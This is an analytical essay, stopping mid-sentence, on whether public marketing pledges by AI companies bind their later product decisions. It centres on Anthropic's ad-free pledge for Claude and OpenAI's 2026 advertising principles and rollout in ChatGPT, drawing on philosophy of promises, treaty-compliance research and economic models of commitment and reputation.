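# Whether Public Marketing Pledges by AI Companies Bind Their Later Product Decisions

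## What counts as a marketing pledge, and what it means for one to bind

A marketing pledge is a public statement to consumers about what a company will or will not do in future, made partly to win or keep customers. Developers of AI assistants have made such pledges about advertising, safety, and what they do with users' conversations. Most of these pledges are a few sentences on a company's website. The company wrote them itself and can usually change them without anyone else's agreement.

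Suppose a company sells an assistant called Harbor and promises that it will never show advertising. Several million people sign up, some because of the promise, and over two years they share medical questions, draft letters and details of their working habits with it. Then subscriptions stop growing while computing costs keep rising, and a free version with ads would bring in a lot of money. Does the promise affect what the company does next?

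### What exactly did the company say?

Suppose Harbor states on its website, "We do not store your conversations." This is a claim about what the company does now, and someone with access to the servers could check whether it was true on the day Harbor published it. Strictly, it implies nothing about next year, though most readers will read it as a lasting policy.

"We will never show ads in Harbor" is a promise about the future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) summarises the views of the philosophers Judith Jarvis Thomson and David Owens. Thomson held that a promise invites someone to rely on the speaker, which means planning around the promised act as well as expecting it. Owens adds that a promise gives the person who receives it a right to require the act.

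"We have no plans to show ads in Harbor" is a statement of intent and gives nobody such a right. It describes only the company's current plans, so the company can change them later without having said anything false. The last category is puffery, which is praise or aspiration too vague for the law to treat as a claim of fact. An example is "Harbor always puts you first," which hardly any conduct would clearly contradict.

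Companies seldom keep these apart. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), for example, contains all four on a single page. A reader who wants to know what a company has ruled out has to check each sentence.

A clearly worded pledge helps only if someone can check whether the company keeps it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), a study of commitments that 16 companies gave the US government, recommends that commitments name a specific goal and the evidence that would show the company had met it. Except for one on public reporting, the commitments it studied gave the public no way to verify compliance. Pledges to consumers vary in how easily users can check them. Any user can see whether Harbor shows ads, but almost none can tell whether its servers keep a deleted conversation.

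Whether a pledge binds also depends on who can release the company from it. Thomas Hobbes argued in the seventeenth century that nobody can be bound to himself alone, because "he that can bind, can release". When a company makes a promise to customers, the customer would ordinarily be the one to release it. But if the company's terms allow it to rewrite the promise whenever it likes, the customer can only stay or leave, and the promise becomes closer to one the company made to itself. Some pledges contain an exit clause, wording that leaves the company room to change course. For example, Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* promises an ad-free assistant and says the company will explain its reasons if it needs to revisit that approach.

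### Keeping a promise and being bound by it

A pledge binds a company when it causes the company to act differently than it otherwise would have. Whether the company has a moral duty to keep the pledge is a separate question, because a company may owe its customers the promised conduct and still give the pledge no thought.

Whether a pledge passes this test is a separate question from whether the company kept it. If Harbor's customers were all law firms paying large annual fees, ads might never have earned enough to be worth the annoyance, and the company would have stayed ad-free even if it had promised nothing, so the promise would have had no effect. Now suppose the company wanted ads in March, held off until the following year because its executives dreaded the headlines, and then left ads out of conversations about health. Although the company broke its promise, the promise still gave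 customers another year without ads and a less intrusive product afterward.

Political scientists have argued over the same problem with treaties, where the data are much better. Governments mostly comply with the treaties they sign, and some scholars took this as evidence that treaties work. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) objected in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that compliance is often high because treaties require little beyond what governments were going to do anyway.

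von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tested the objection on Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, under which a country undertakes not to restrict payments for its current international transactions. An earlier analysis by Beth Simmons had found signatories up to 27% less likely to impose restrictions than non-signatories. Von Stein went back over the same records, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, and looked at what governments did before they signed. About four years ahead of signature, the share of future signatories with restrictions in place fell from 70% to 31%. With other measured factors held constant, the behaviour of countries in those four years was statistically indistinguishable from that of countries that had already signed. Much of the change had come first and the signature afterwards. Von Stein concluded that the legal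 commitment had little constraining power of its own.

Von Stein compares the mistake to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug. Any later difference in health between those who took it and those who didn't may come from the drug or from whatever made people choose it, and comparing the two groups cannot separate these causes.

*The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) disputes this conclusion. It accepts that selection is a real problem but objects to the statistical method, partly because the method makes strong assumptions about how the unmeasured factors are distributed. It also argues that a treaty can screen and constrain at once, so evidence that willing states sign first does not show that signing has no effect on them. That seems right, but anyone who claims that a commitment caused good conduct still needs more proof than the conduct itself.

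Self-selection is probably worse with marketing pledges than with treaties. A company chooses the subject, wording and timing of its own promise, and it will naturally prefer to renounce things it does not want. There are also too few companies to correct for this with a large sample, though comparing them helps a little. Claude showed no ads on 6 December 2026, but neither did Google's Gemini app or Perplexity, according to *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (Zoltan, 2026). Anthropic's promise does not explain the absence of ads in the other two products. Google is hiring someone to bring ads to Gemini, and if the products differ once the companies face similar pressure, that would be better evidence of whether pledges bind than their current similarity.

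While a company prefers to stay ad-free anyway, it matters little to customers whether its pledge to do so binds. A pledge that only reveals a company's existing preferences is still useful information, provided that companies with other preferences do not make the same pledge. The pledge is tested only when those preferences change. A company that stayed ad-free because ads were unprofitable will have no reason to stay ad-free once they become profitable, and only a binding pledge will protect customers then.

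### What would count as evidence?

Forgone revenue is the most direct sign that something constrained a company. If Harbor's owner knew it could earn a large sum from ads and went without it for several years, something held it back, though not necessarily the promise. Even without a promise, ads might have driven away subscribers who brought in more money than the advertisers would have, so any estimate of forgone revenue has to subtract those losses.

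A delayed launch is evidence that a pledge was binding if a dated plan shows when the launch was due. Without such a plan, the delay may only reflect slow engineering. A narrower product is stronger evidence when its limits match the pledge's wording. If Harbor had promised never to use health conversations for advertising, and its new ad system excludes health conversations and little else, the match is probably not a coincidence.

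The best evidence that a pledge binds would be a record of an internal dispute in which someone got a profitable feature dropped by citing the pledge. Such records mostly reach the public through lawsuits, leaks and former employees, so their absence proves little, and those that surface come disproportionately from companies in trouble.

A company's retreat after protest is easy to observe, but it is harder to tell whether a pledge caused it. In October 2026, Meta postponed new terms on AI crawling, the automated copying of web pages, after publishers complained, Rijo (2026) reported in *Meta delays its AI terms to November 20*. Meta had made consumers no promise about this. The episode suggests that complaints can delay a large company's plans even without a pledge, so a retreat is evidence that a pledge binds only if protesters could use the company's own words against it and the company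 conceded more as a result.

### Why a sincere promise can stop being worth keeping

Economists call a promise like the one Harbor's owner made time-inconsistent, meaning that it is worth making today but worth breaking once others have relied on it. Kydland and Prescott (1977) described this problem for governments in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, and nobody would if they believed it would never pay for dams and levees there. But people know the government will find the houses worth protecting once they are built, so they build them, and the government pays for the levees.

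A second example is closer to the commercial case. The Nobel Prize's *Business Cycles and Time-consistent Economic Policy* (2004) retells how a government can pledge a tax cut to encourage investment, then withdraw it to raise revenue once the investments are made. The investors cannot easily take their money back out. Harbor's customers have also invested, by building up stored conversations and habits while the promise stood, and they would lose these by moving to a rival. By the time ads look attractive, the promise has already brought those customers in, and keeping it is mostly an expense for the company.

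None of this requires bad faith, since the governments in these examples want what their citizens want and take the whole future into account. Kydland and Prescott attribute the problem to the lack of any mechanism that makes later decision makers consider how expectations of their decisions affect people's choices now. Turnover makes this worse. The Cleveland Fed's *Time consistent rules in monetary and fiscal policy* observes that an elected government cannot commit its successor, and companies also change chief executives and owners. A company also has a motive the benevolent government lacks, because its profits can diverge from its customers' interests. In a 2024 warning quoted in The Trichordist's *@FTC to AI (and other) Companies* (2025), the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, said that AI developers constantly want more data, that their own users are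 the readiest source, and that many developers have already promised those users privacy.

Customers who expect this will discount the promise from the start, which also hurts a company that wants to be believed. The usual remedy is a commitment device, an arrangement made now that penalizes or prevents a later change of mind. The Nobel Prize's *Conflict and cooperation through the lens of game theory* (2005) describes the work of Thomas Schelling, who showed why a party can benefit from worsening its own options, as a general does by burning the bridge behind the army.

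*Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) places commitment devices on a spectrum from hard to soft. A savings account that forfeits its interest when the owner misses a monthly deposit is hard. A separate account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation" is soft, because the only penalty for raiding it is guilt. A promise in a blog post with nothing to enforce it is close to the soft end. The paper limits its definition to devices people use to control themselves, whereas company pledges are mainly meant to influence others, which puts them closer to Schelling's account of commitment. The Cleveland Fed's commentary adds that a rule needs tough penalties for amending it as well as for violating it. Companies' terms of service make this easy to overlook, but a company penalized only for breaking a rule can change the rule first.

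A harder commitment is not always better, though. Bryan and colleagues imagine a runner who agrees to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks any part of a ten-mile training run. The contract assumes that she judges better before the run than during it, but she may judge better halfway through, when she knows more about how the run is affecting her. Harbor's owner might likewise discover that its subscription price shuts out millions of people who would gladly accept a few ads. This makes an exit clause defensible, but customers need to know how much the company would lose by using it.

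### How pledges end

A pledge to keep Harbor free of ads can end in several ways. In an open breach, the company shows ads while the promise is still on its website. In an announced amendment, it publishes a notice that free accounts will carry ads from June and explains why. In a redefinition, it keeps the wording but changes what the wording covers, for example by showing "sponsored suggestions" that it maintains are not ads. In a quiet removal, it deletes the promise from a help page without notifying users.

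Gateway Learning, the company behind the Hooked on Phonics reading courses, is an early example of a company accused of quietly changing its policy. According to Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024), the FTC charged it two decades earlier with changing its privacy policy to let it share customers' data with third parties, without telling the customers or getting their consent. The agency's 2024 warning to AI companies concerned the same practice, which may be unlawful when the new terms apply to data collected under the old ones.

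Some of these endings are easier to see than others, which distorts any count of broken promises. In an open breach, anyone can compare the promise with the conduct, so a company with competent lawyers will usually avoid one. A company can also quietly remove a pledge months before it changes its conduct, and by then only an archived copy of the page shows the conflict. Redefinition is the hardest to score because the company can go on saying that it kept its word. Announced amendment is the most candid of the four, but a pledge does not bind a company that gives notice and reasons and then does exactly what it would have done anyway.

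Hobbes thought that promises bind because people fear the consequences of breaking them. An AI company that breaks a marketing pledge may lose customers, face an investigation by a consumer protection agency, or have to pay court-awarded damages. Its charter or ownership structure may also take the decision out of its managers' hands. How much the company has to fear depends first on what it wrote.

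## What the 2026 promises about ads in Claude and ChatGPT forbid, and what the companies have done since

OpenAI set out its promises about advertising on 16 January 2026, in the same post that announced ads for ChatGPT. Anthropic announced on 4 February that its assistant, Claude, would not carry any ads, so a single sponsored link would break its promise. OpenAI promised to run ads in certain ways, and that kind of promise can weaken gradually without any one step looking like a breach.

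### What Anthropic ruled out

Anthropic wrote that "Claude will remain ad-free." It said this means users won't see sponsored links beside their conversations, advertisers won't influence Claude's responses, and the responses won't contain third-party product placements that users "did not ask for".

The ban on sponsored links is unqualified. Elsewhere in the post, Anthropic concedes that opt-in ads might be less objectionable, but it rejects them too. The ban on product placements is looser because it covers only placements users did not ask for. Someone who asks Claude to recommend running shoes has, in a sense, asked for products. But if a shoe company had paid for its place among the recommendations, the ban on advertiser influence would still apply.

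A commission is harder to classify. Anthropic says it looks forward to "agentic commerce", in which Claude completes a purchase or booking for the user. Suppose the shop then pays Anthropic a percentage of each sale. No link would be sponsored, and the user would have started the transaction, as Anthropic says users should. But Anthropic would earn money if Claude recommended buying new shoes and nothing if it recommended keeping the old ones. Anthropic's post does not mention commissions. In it, Anthropic says that Claude's only incentive today is to give a helpful answer and adds, "We'd like to preserve that". This statement of intent is weaker than the promise that Claude "will remain ad-free".

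Read literally, the ban on advertiser influence promises more than Anthropic can deliver. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, distinguish paid advertising from steering by outsiders, who can word a product description so that a model favours the product without paying the model's developer. Anthropic can therefore refuse to sell influence and still not be sure that sellers never gain any. The promise also concerns Anthropic's own users, and the post does not prohibit other businesses that build products on Claude from putting ads in their own apps.

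Anthropic ends a paragraph about access with what looks like an exit clause. It first says that it wants to bring Claude to more people without selling their attention or data to advertisers. It lists what it is doing instead, including training for educators in more than 60 countries, discounts for nonprofits, and investment in the smaller models behind its free version. It says it may also offer cheaper subscriptions and regional prices. Then it says that if it needs to "revisit this approach", it will be transparent about its reasons.

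"This approach" could mean only the discounts and pricing plans. In that case, Anthropic could not put ads in Claude without breaking its ad-free promise. But the phrase could also mean the whole business model, which Anthropic describes under the heading "Our approach" as enterprise contracts and paid subscriptions. Anthropic could then introduce ads, explain why, and say it had kept its promise. The broader meaning seems somewhat more likely, partly because of that heading and partly because the approach described in the paragraph is to widen access without advertisers. Under either reading, Anthropic promises only to give reasons, not to give them before the change or to offer anything to users who joined because of the ad-free promise.

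Anthropic launched the policy with a multimillion-dollar Super Bowl campaign criticizing OpenAI's decision, the trade site PPC Land reported. In the commercials, a chatbot interrupted its personal advice to pitch a product. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X that they were funny but dishonest, because OpenAI would never run ads that way. Altman had a point as far as OpenAI's written policy went, since the company had said 19 days earlier that ads would be separate from ChatGPT's answers and would not influence them. The campaign also took Anthropic's promise to television viewers who would not have read it on a company blog, which should make a reversal more embarrassing.

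### OpenAI's five principles

OpenAI grouped its promises under five headings. Under the vaguest, "mission alignment", the company says it pursues advertising only to support its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. This promise is close to puffery. Almost any profitable ad business would fit it, since OpenAI can always say that the money pays for wider access.

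"Answer independence" is much more specific. OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and are always separate from them and clearly labelled. Under "conversation privacy", it promises to keep users' conversations private from advertisers and never to sell users' data to them. This limits what advertisers can see, but OpenAI itself still has to process a conversation to match an ad to it.

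The "Choice and control" principle lets users turn off personalization and clear the data used for ads. OpenAI also says it will always offer a way to avoid ads, "including a paid tier that's ad-free", which a single ad-free tier would satisfy. The same post says that the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscriptions "will not include ads", but without the word "always". PPC Land took this to mean that those subscriptions would stay ad-free however the wider rollout went. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, a news analysis from early 2026, instead noted that OpenAI had left open the possibility of ads on more of its paid tiers, which is closer to the wording. OpenAI could put ads in Plus, at $20 a month, and still honour the principle by keeping them out of Pro, at $200.

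Under the last heading, "long-term value", OpenAI says it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and puts user trust and user experience ahead of revenue. The first claim is specific enough to be false, because engineers can choose whether to optimize for time spent. The second is harder to refute, because a company can usually argue that a profitable decision also served its users.

These principles have no end date, but only some explicitly cover the future. OpenAI uses "always" or "never" for labelling, data sales and the ad-free option. Its sentences on answers and time spent are in the present tense, so, read strictly, they describe what the company was doing in January. When the ads went live on 9 February, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) ended by listing independent answers, private conversations and meaningful control for users as things that "will always remain true",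 but it did not list time spent.

OpenAI limited two further protections to a test whose end it did not date or define. "During our test", it wrote, it would not show ads to users who said they were under 18 or whom it predicted to be under 18. It also would not show ads near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics. These may be the protections that parents and patients care about most.

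| | Anthropic, 4 February 2026 | OpenAI's principles, 16 January 2026 | OpenAI's limits on the test, 16 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct forbidden | Sponsored links beside conversations, advertiser influence on responses, placements users did not ask for | Ads that influence answers, unlabelled ads, giving advertisers conversations or selling them data, optimizing for time spent, removing every ad-free option | Ads for users known or predicted to be under 18, ads near topics such as health and politics |
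| Products covered | Claude, but not other companies' products built on it | ChatGPT, with at least one paid tier free of ads | The Free and Go tiers of ChatGPT |
| Duration | No end date | No end date, but only some promises say "always" or "never" | Until the test ends |
| Could an outsider check? | Easily for links, hardly at all for influence | Easily for labels and the ad-free option, hardly at all for influence, data sales or time spent | Largely, by using test accounts |
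| Exit clause | Reasons if it must "revisit this approach", which may or may not cover ads | None stated, though OpenAI says it will "refine how ads show up" | Built in, because the limits apply only to the test |
| Remedy for users | None | None | None |

### Was "last resort" a promise?

Critics of ChatGPT's ads often quote Altman's 2024 description of advertising as a "last resort". Fast Company reports that in the same remark, made in an interview at Harvard Business School, Altman said he would pursue ads if they were the only way to give people around the world access to high-quality AI services.

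This was not a promise. Altman told an audience what he preferred and named a condition under which he would act otherwise.

When Altman confirmed the ads in January 2026, he cited the cost of computing and the need to serve people who would rather not pay, according to Storyboard18. That is roughly the same purpose he gave in 2024. But he had also called ads a last resort then, and OpenAI did not claim to have reached that point. Its January post describes the subscription and enterprise businesses as "already strong" and presents ads as one part of a diverse revenue model. A company on its last resort would not normally describe its other options that way. Altman seems to have changed his mind about how bad ads would be, or about how much he wanted the revenue, without breaking any commitment.

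### From a test to 89 countries

OpenAI began testing ads on 9 February with logged-in adults in the United States on the Free and $8-a-month Go tiers. PPC Land reported a starting price of about $60 per thousand ad impressions. On 26 March, OpenAI reported that its measures of consumer trust had not changed and said it would expand to Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

OpenAI's ad business then grew quickly. The Next Web (2026) put its annualized revenue, meaning what it would earn in a year at its current pace, at $100 million at the start of April. In May, OpenAI opened a self-service system that let US businesses of any size buy ads. On 31 August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced an annualized rate of $1 billion. By then, most campaigns used cost-per-click pricing, where the advertiser pays only when somebody clicks, or a system that optimizes for an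 outcome such as a sale.

Reports disagree on how many countries have the ads. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83 for October, up from 63 in September, but OpenAI's announcement, *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, gives 89. Adding 26 countries to 63 also gives 89, so 83 looks like an error. The announcement also reports that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and over 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week.

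OpenAI has signed deals for Magnite and PubMatic, whose software places ads across many websites, to help sell ad space in ChatGPT, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. Advertisers set budgets, place bids and upload ads through that software. None of this conflicts with the January principles, which do not limit how many ads OpenAI shows, where it shows them or who sells them.

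### How ChatGPT matches an ad to a conversation the advertiser never sees

OpenAI can show ads that fit what a user has just typed without breaking its promise of privacy, because it does the matching itself.

An advertiser gives OpenAI the ad, a landing page and some hints about the contexts in which the ad would be relevant. When someone chats with ChatGPT, the ad system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and looks for ads with similar embeddings. A language model trained for the purpose also reads the conversation and selects candidate ads, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). Osmundson (2026) adds in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that this system interprets what a user wants from several turns of a conversation,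 not just the latest message.

The candidates then compete in what Qiu and Mei, drawing on OpenAI's documentation, describe as a second-price auction weighted by relevance. In the textbook version, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. The advertisers don't need to see the conversation that produced the scores. Suppose a tent company bids $2 a click with a relevance of 0.6, and a bank bids $4 with a relevance of 0.2. The tent company wins by 1.2 to 0.8 and pays about $1.33 a click, since $1.33 times 0.6 is roughly 0.8.

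After an ad runs, OpenAI tells the advertiser only the total number of people who saw or clicked it. Advertisers can also add tracking codes to an ad's link, according to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*. The codes are the same for everyone who clicks, so they identify the ad and not the conversation. But if an ad for debt advice is shown mainly to people discussing debt, the advertiser can guess what a visitor was talking about, and narrower targeting makes that guess more accurate. OpenAI seems to have recognized this, since it promised guardrails against narrow targeting in February, but it didn't say how narrow is too narrow.

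The ad system also runs separately from the one that writes ChatGPT's replies, so a failure in one does not delay the other. Search Engine Land reported that, according to OpenAI, the model has no information about when ads are present and cannot refer to them unless a user asks. If so, an advertiser's bid cannot directly affect an answer while ChatGPT is writing it. Even with the systems separate, OpenAI could train the model in ways that gradually make users more likely to want what advertisers sell. There is no public evidence that it does this, and the principle of answer independence would forbid it.

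### Where OpenAI's promises have loosened

In January, OpenAI planned to choose ads "based on your current conversation". It made its first change within 24 days, and by the February launch it was also using past chats and past interactions with ads. In August, it described this additional information as context from "the user's broader ChatGPT experience", depending on the country and the user's settings. OpenAI's October help page for advertisers, *Creating ads for ChatGPT Ads* (2026), uses nearly the same words.

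OpenAI did not break a principle by doing this, because it had introduced the January plan with "To start" and users can still turn personalization off. But people who shared private matters with ChatGPT in 2025 could not have known that those conversations might later help choose an ad, and anyone who read only the January post would have thought the conversations would not be used that way.

OpenAI announced its ad test for logged-in adults, but Digiday's *'Expand thoughtfully'* reported that by May advertisers in the United States could also reach people who were not logged in. To protect minors, OpenAI promised to keep ads out of "accounts" where it knows or predicts that the user is under 18, but a logged-out visitor has no account. OpenAI may well screen such visitors in some other way, though its promise does not require it to.

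It is also unclear whether the two temporary protections still apply. OpenAI stopped describing the ads as an experiment during 2026. It called them a "pilot" in its March update, but its August milestone post has a section headed "From an early pilot to a global platform". If the test is over, so is the period for which OpenAI promised to keep ads away from minors and from health and politics, though it has not announced an end to either protection. In January, OpenAI said that ads "are not eligible" to appear near sensitive topics. On its help page for advertisers, it now says that its safeguards "are designed to prevent" ads in sensitive settings, and that its policy is to place ads only near chats that are safe and appropriate. The newer wording describes an aim, and it appears under the heading "Brand safety", in guidance meant for companies worried about their image.

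OpenAI's promise about time spent has become harder to find. OpenAI has not withdrawn it, since it still refers readers to its ads principles, but it did not repeat the promise in the February launch post or in either of its long August announcements. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026), for example, covers labelling, answers, data sales, personalization and ad-free plans, but not time spent. The omission may be innocent, since companies shorten their own policies for many reasons. But of all the principles, this one conflicts most directly with an ad business, because longer and more frequent conversations create more places to put an ad.

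Cost-per-click pricing changes that temptation but doesn't remove it. OpenAI earns more from pay-per-view ads by showing more of them, but when advertisers pay for clicks or sales, it also earns more if users become more willing to buy. The answer directly above the ad is the most likely influence on that willingness. The change in pricing therefore puts more pressure on OpenAI's promise of answer independence, so it matters more that someone outside the company can check whether the promise is kept.

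New formats may test the promise to keep ads separate. The January post already raised the possibility of users asking an ad questions. In April, The Next Web described a conversational format that the advertising company Smartly was helping to build, and warned that it could blur the line between commercial and ordinary content. In September, OpenAI began testing agents sponsored by businesses with some US advertisers, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场，覆盖国家增至89个* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters. If a hotel chain's agent recommends the chain's hotels inside ChatGPT, OpenAI can say that the agent's words are an ad rather than a ChatGPT answer. That would be fair if the ad were clearly labeled, but the promise would then protect only the parts of the conversation that OpenAI still counts as ChatGPT's.

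OpenAI had reserved this freedom in writing in February, when it said it would "evolve" the program to support more formats and buying models and to build new ways for businesses to interact with consumers. *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026) quoted that statement the next day and commented, "Truck, meet wide open hole." The comment slightly overstates OpenAI's freedom, since the principles do rule out some changes. As of December 2026, nothing in the public record shows OpenAI selling conversations, hiding the labels on its ads or removing its ad-free plans.

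Anthropic predicted in its February post that advertising incentives "tend to expand over time" once a company introduces them. The first ten months fit that prediction fairly well in terms of the data OpenAI uses, the people it reaches and the formats it tries.

### What outsiders have been able to check

The most careful outside study so far is *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, which Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published on 5 August. They ran a sock puppet audit, creating accounts for 91 fictitious users and recording what ChatGPT showed each one. Lower-income profiles were more likely to see ads, and most of the ads were for consumer goods, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. In October, Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) presented the work to a wider audience in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on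 ChatGPT*, describing it as a large-scale analysis of the free and low-cost tiers.

The finding on income does not contradict OpenAI's promises, because the company never said it would show ads evenly, but it complicates the claim that ads serve everyone by widening access. People who cannot afford Plus already see more ads than people who can, and the audit suggests that income also matters among people without an ad-free plan. The cause could be OpenAI's matching system, advertisers' choices, or differences in what the fictitious users talked about. Ninety-one accounts are enough to reveal a pattern like this, but with so few it is hard to separate the explanations.

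A commercial count covers more conversations but measures only how often ads appear. *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* (Robinson, 2026) reported that Evertune, a marketing software company, had found ads in about 13% of more than 400,000 ChatGPT responses. Across 12 categories of prompts, the rate was lowest for games, at 6.7%. Evertune has a commercial interest in the subject, but others could repeat the count.

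Methods like these work for anything that appears on the screen. Researchers can check whether ads are labeled, whether a paid plan is free of ads, and whether ads appear next to questions about depression. They could also test the protection for minors by creating accounts that give a teenager's age. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how ChatGPT could recognize every sensitive topic among billions of personal questions. It probably cannot, but an audit could estimate how often it fails.

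Answer independence is much harder to audit. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is a product, u is the user's preferences, and c is the context, such as the conversation so far. The first term is the chance that the system recommends the product under a commercial intervention, π. The second is the chance that it would recommend the product to the same user in the same context without the intervention. If ChatGPT suggests a tent to 30% of people planning a camping trip, and would have suggested it to 20% of them without the intervention, the influence is ten percentage points.

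An outsider can measure the 30% by asking ChatGPT many times, but has no access to a version of ChatGPT that never had advertisers. Comparing the free tier with a paid one would reveal influence that operates only where ads appear, but not influence that entered through training, because both tiers could share the same trained model. Differences between the tiers might also have other causes. According to the NYU Stern article, users cannot tell whether OpenAI has subtly tuned responses towards a product unless they can see the company's training data and methods. Qiu and Mei cite experiments in which users often failed to detect ads that researchers had worked into a chatbot's replies.

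The same difficulty applies to Anthropic. Anyone can see that Claude shows no sponsored links, but users cannot audit its recommendations any better than ChatGPT's. They have less reason to worry about Claude's, however, because Anthropic has no advertisers to please by slanting an answer.

### What the promises have cost so far

Claude still had no ads in early December 2026. On 26 October, Anthropic filed an S-1, the registration document a company needs to sell shares to the public in the United States. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no ad tier or sponsored answers in the business the filing describes, and no sign that the company intends to sell ads.

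That is good evidence about Anthropic's current business but not a further promise. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the public benefit purpose in the company's charter as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. That purpose does not mention advertising and is so broad that it could allow the company to accept ads or refuse them. Investors may have legal claims if the filing misleads them.

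Staying ad-free has probably cost Anthropic very little. Its revenue from subscriptions and usage fees was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $46 billion a year at that rate. An ad business as large as ChatGPT's was in August would have added about 2% to that revenue, and Anthropic could hardly have built one that large because it lacks the audience. Emarketer's Nate Elliott told MediaPost for its article *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* that Claude has a solid base of business users but is "just not competitive" as a consumer platform.

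Anthropic's largest customers bring in enough revenue that it has had no pressing need to try ads. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports from the filing that 11,900 customers spend more than $100,000. Even at $100,000 each, they would bring in $1.19 billion, more than ChatGPT ads would earn in a year at the August rate. This revenue doesn't fully explain the absence of ads, since Anthropic could keep business accounts ad-free and show ads only to people who pay nothing, as OpenAI does.

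The pledge also gave Anthropic a theme for its Super Bowl commercials. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* cites an analysis that found online reactions to those commercials were more positive than reactions to OpenAI's. Once that benefit is counted, the pledge may so far have cost Anthropic nothing overall, or even left it better off. By the test of forgone revenue, there is no sign yet that the pledge has stopped Anthropic from doing anything it wanted to do.

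That could change if business revenue stalled while Anthropic's computing bills came due. The company would then have more reason to show ads to its large free audience, which would be the first real test of its pledge. Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing, Rijo reports, and it had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026 despite a profitable second quarter. It also held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so the pressure is not immediate.

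OpenAI's promises have had more chance to cost it money, because it sells ads and must turn some away. Health is the clearest case. In an OpenAI survey cited by Fortune (2026), three in five Americans said they had recently used AI tools for health questions, and advertisers would presumably pay well to appear beside those conversations. OpenAI also gives up ad revenue on its main paid plans and lets Free tier users opt out of ads in exchange for fewer daily messages, an option its January principles did not specifically require.

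It is less clear that the promises caused this restraint. Many advertisers do not want to appear next to a conversation about suicide, and people who pay $20 a month might cancel if ads arrived. In their survey of official policies, Qiu and Mei found that the large AI services that carry ads generally keep them visibly separate from the response. They report that Microsoft, for example, says it also places ads below the response in its Copilot assistant. This pattern suggests a shared cause, such as caution about a new product or fear of losing users' trust. OpenAI has not said how much revenue its limits cost, or whether it ever turned down a profitable format because of its January promises.

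## When reputation and competition make a promise worth keeping

Suppose no court or regulator will ever enforce Harbor's promise to stay free of ads, and its owner cares only about money. The promise might still hold, because customers who feel cheated can leave. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when that threat is strong enough to make a firm keep its promise. They made the same assumptions about the law and the managers, and added others that strongly favor customers. In their model, if a firm sells one buyer something worse than it promised, all buyers know by their next purchase, and the firm never again sells anything whose quality buyers can't check in advance.

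Even then the threat can fail. When competition pushes the price down to the cost of production, a firm makes no profit on future sales, so it loses nothing when they disappear and always profits by cheating. The threat works only if customers pay a premium above cost, which Klein and Leffler call "protection money". A firm that cheats gets one period of extra profit but gives up the premium on all its later sales, so it keeps its promise if those premiums are worth more than the extra profit. Its brand then serves as a kind of collateral, which it forfeits by cheating.

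An AI company that sells subscriptions for less than the cost of computing would save money if those subscribers left. It therefore has a financial reason to keep its promises to them only if it expects to profit from them later.

Klein and Leffler also describe what weakens the threat. If word of cheating spreads poorly, or new customers keep arriving who haven't heard it, cheating becomes more profitable and the premium has to rise. If everyone knows when a firm will close, no premium can secure its promises in the final period. Customers who foresee this won't trust the firm in the period before that either, and so on back to the start, although an uncertain closing date can prevent this. A growing firm needs a smaller premium than a stable one because more of its profit lies ahead. Harbor's owner started thinking about ads only when subscriptions stopped growing, which is when the firm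 would need a larger premium.

The model also makes keeping a promise look easier than it would be for Harbor. In the model, a firm that cheats loses every customer after one period, but a company that puts ads in a chatbot keeps earning from everyone who stays.

### Whether an expensive commercial makes a promise more believable

Anthropic spent millions of dollars telling Super Bowl viewers that Claude would have no ads. Economists have a theory of why such spending might persuade a sceptical buyer. *Advertising as Information* (Nelson, 1974) separates qualities that buyers can inspect before they buy, such as the style of a dress, from those they learn only by using the product, such as the taste of canned tuna. Nelson argued that for products like tuna, where a buyer's main power is to refuse to buy the brand again, the most useful information in a commercial is that the company paid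 for it.

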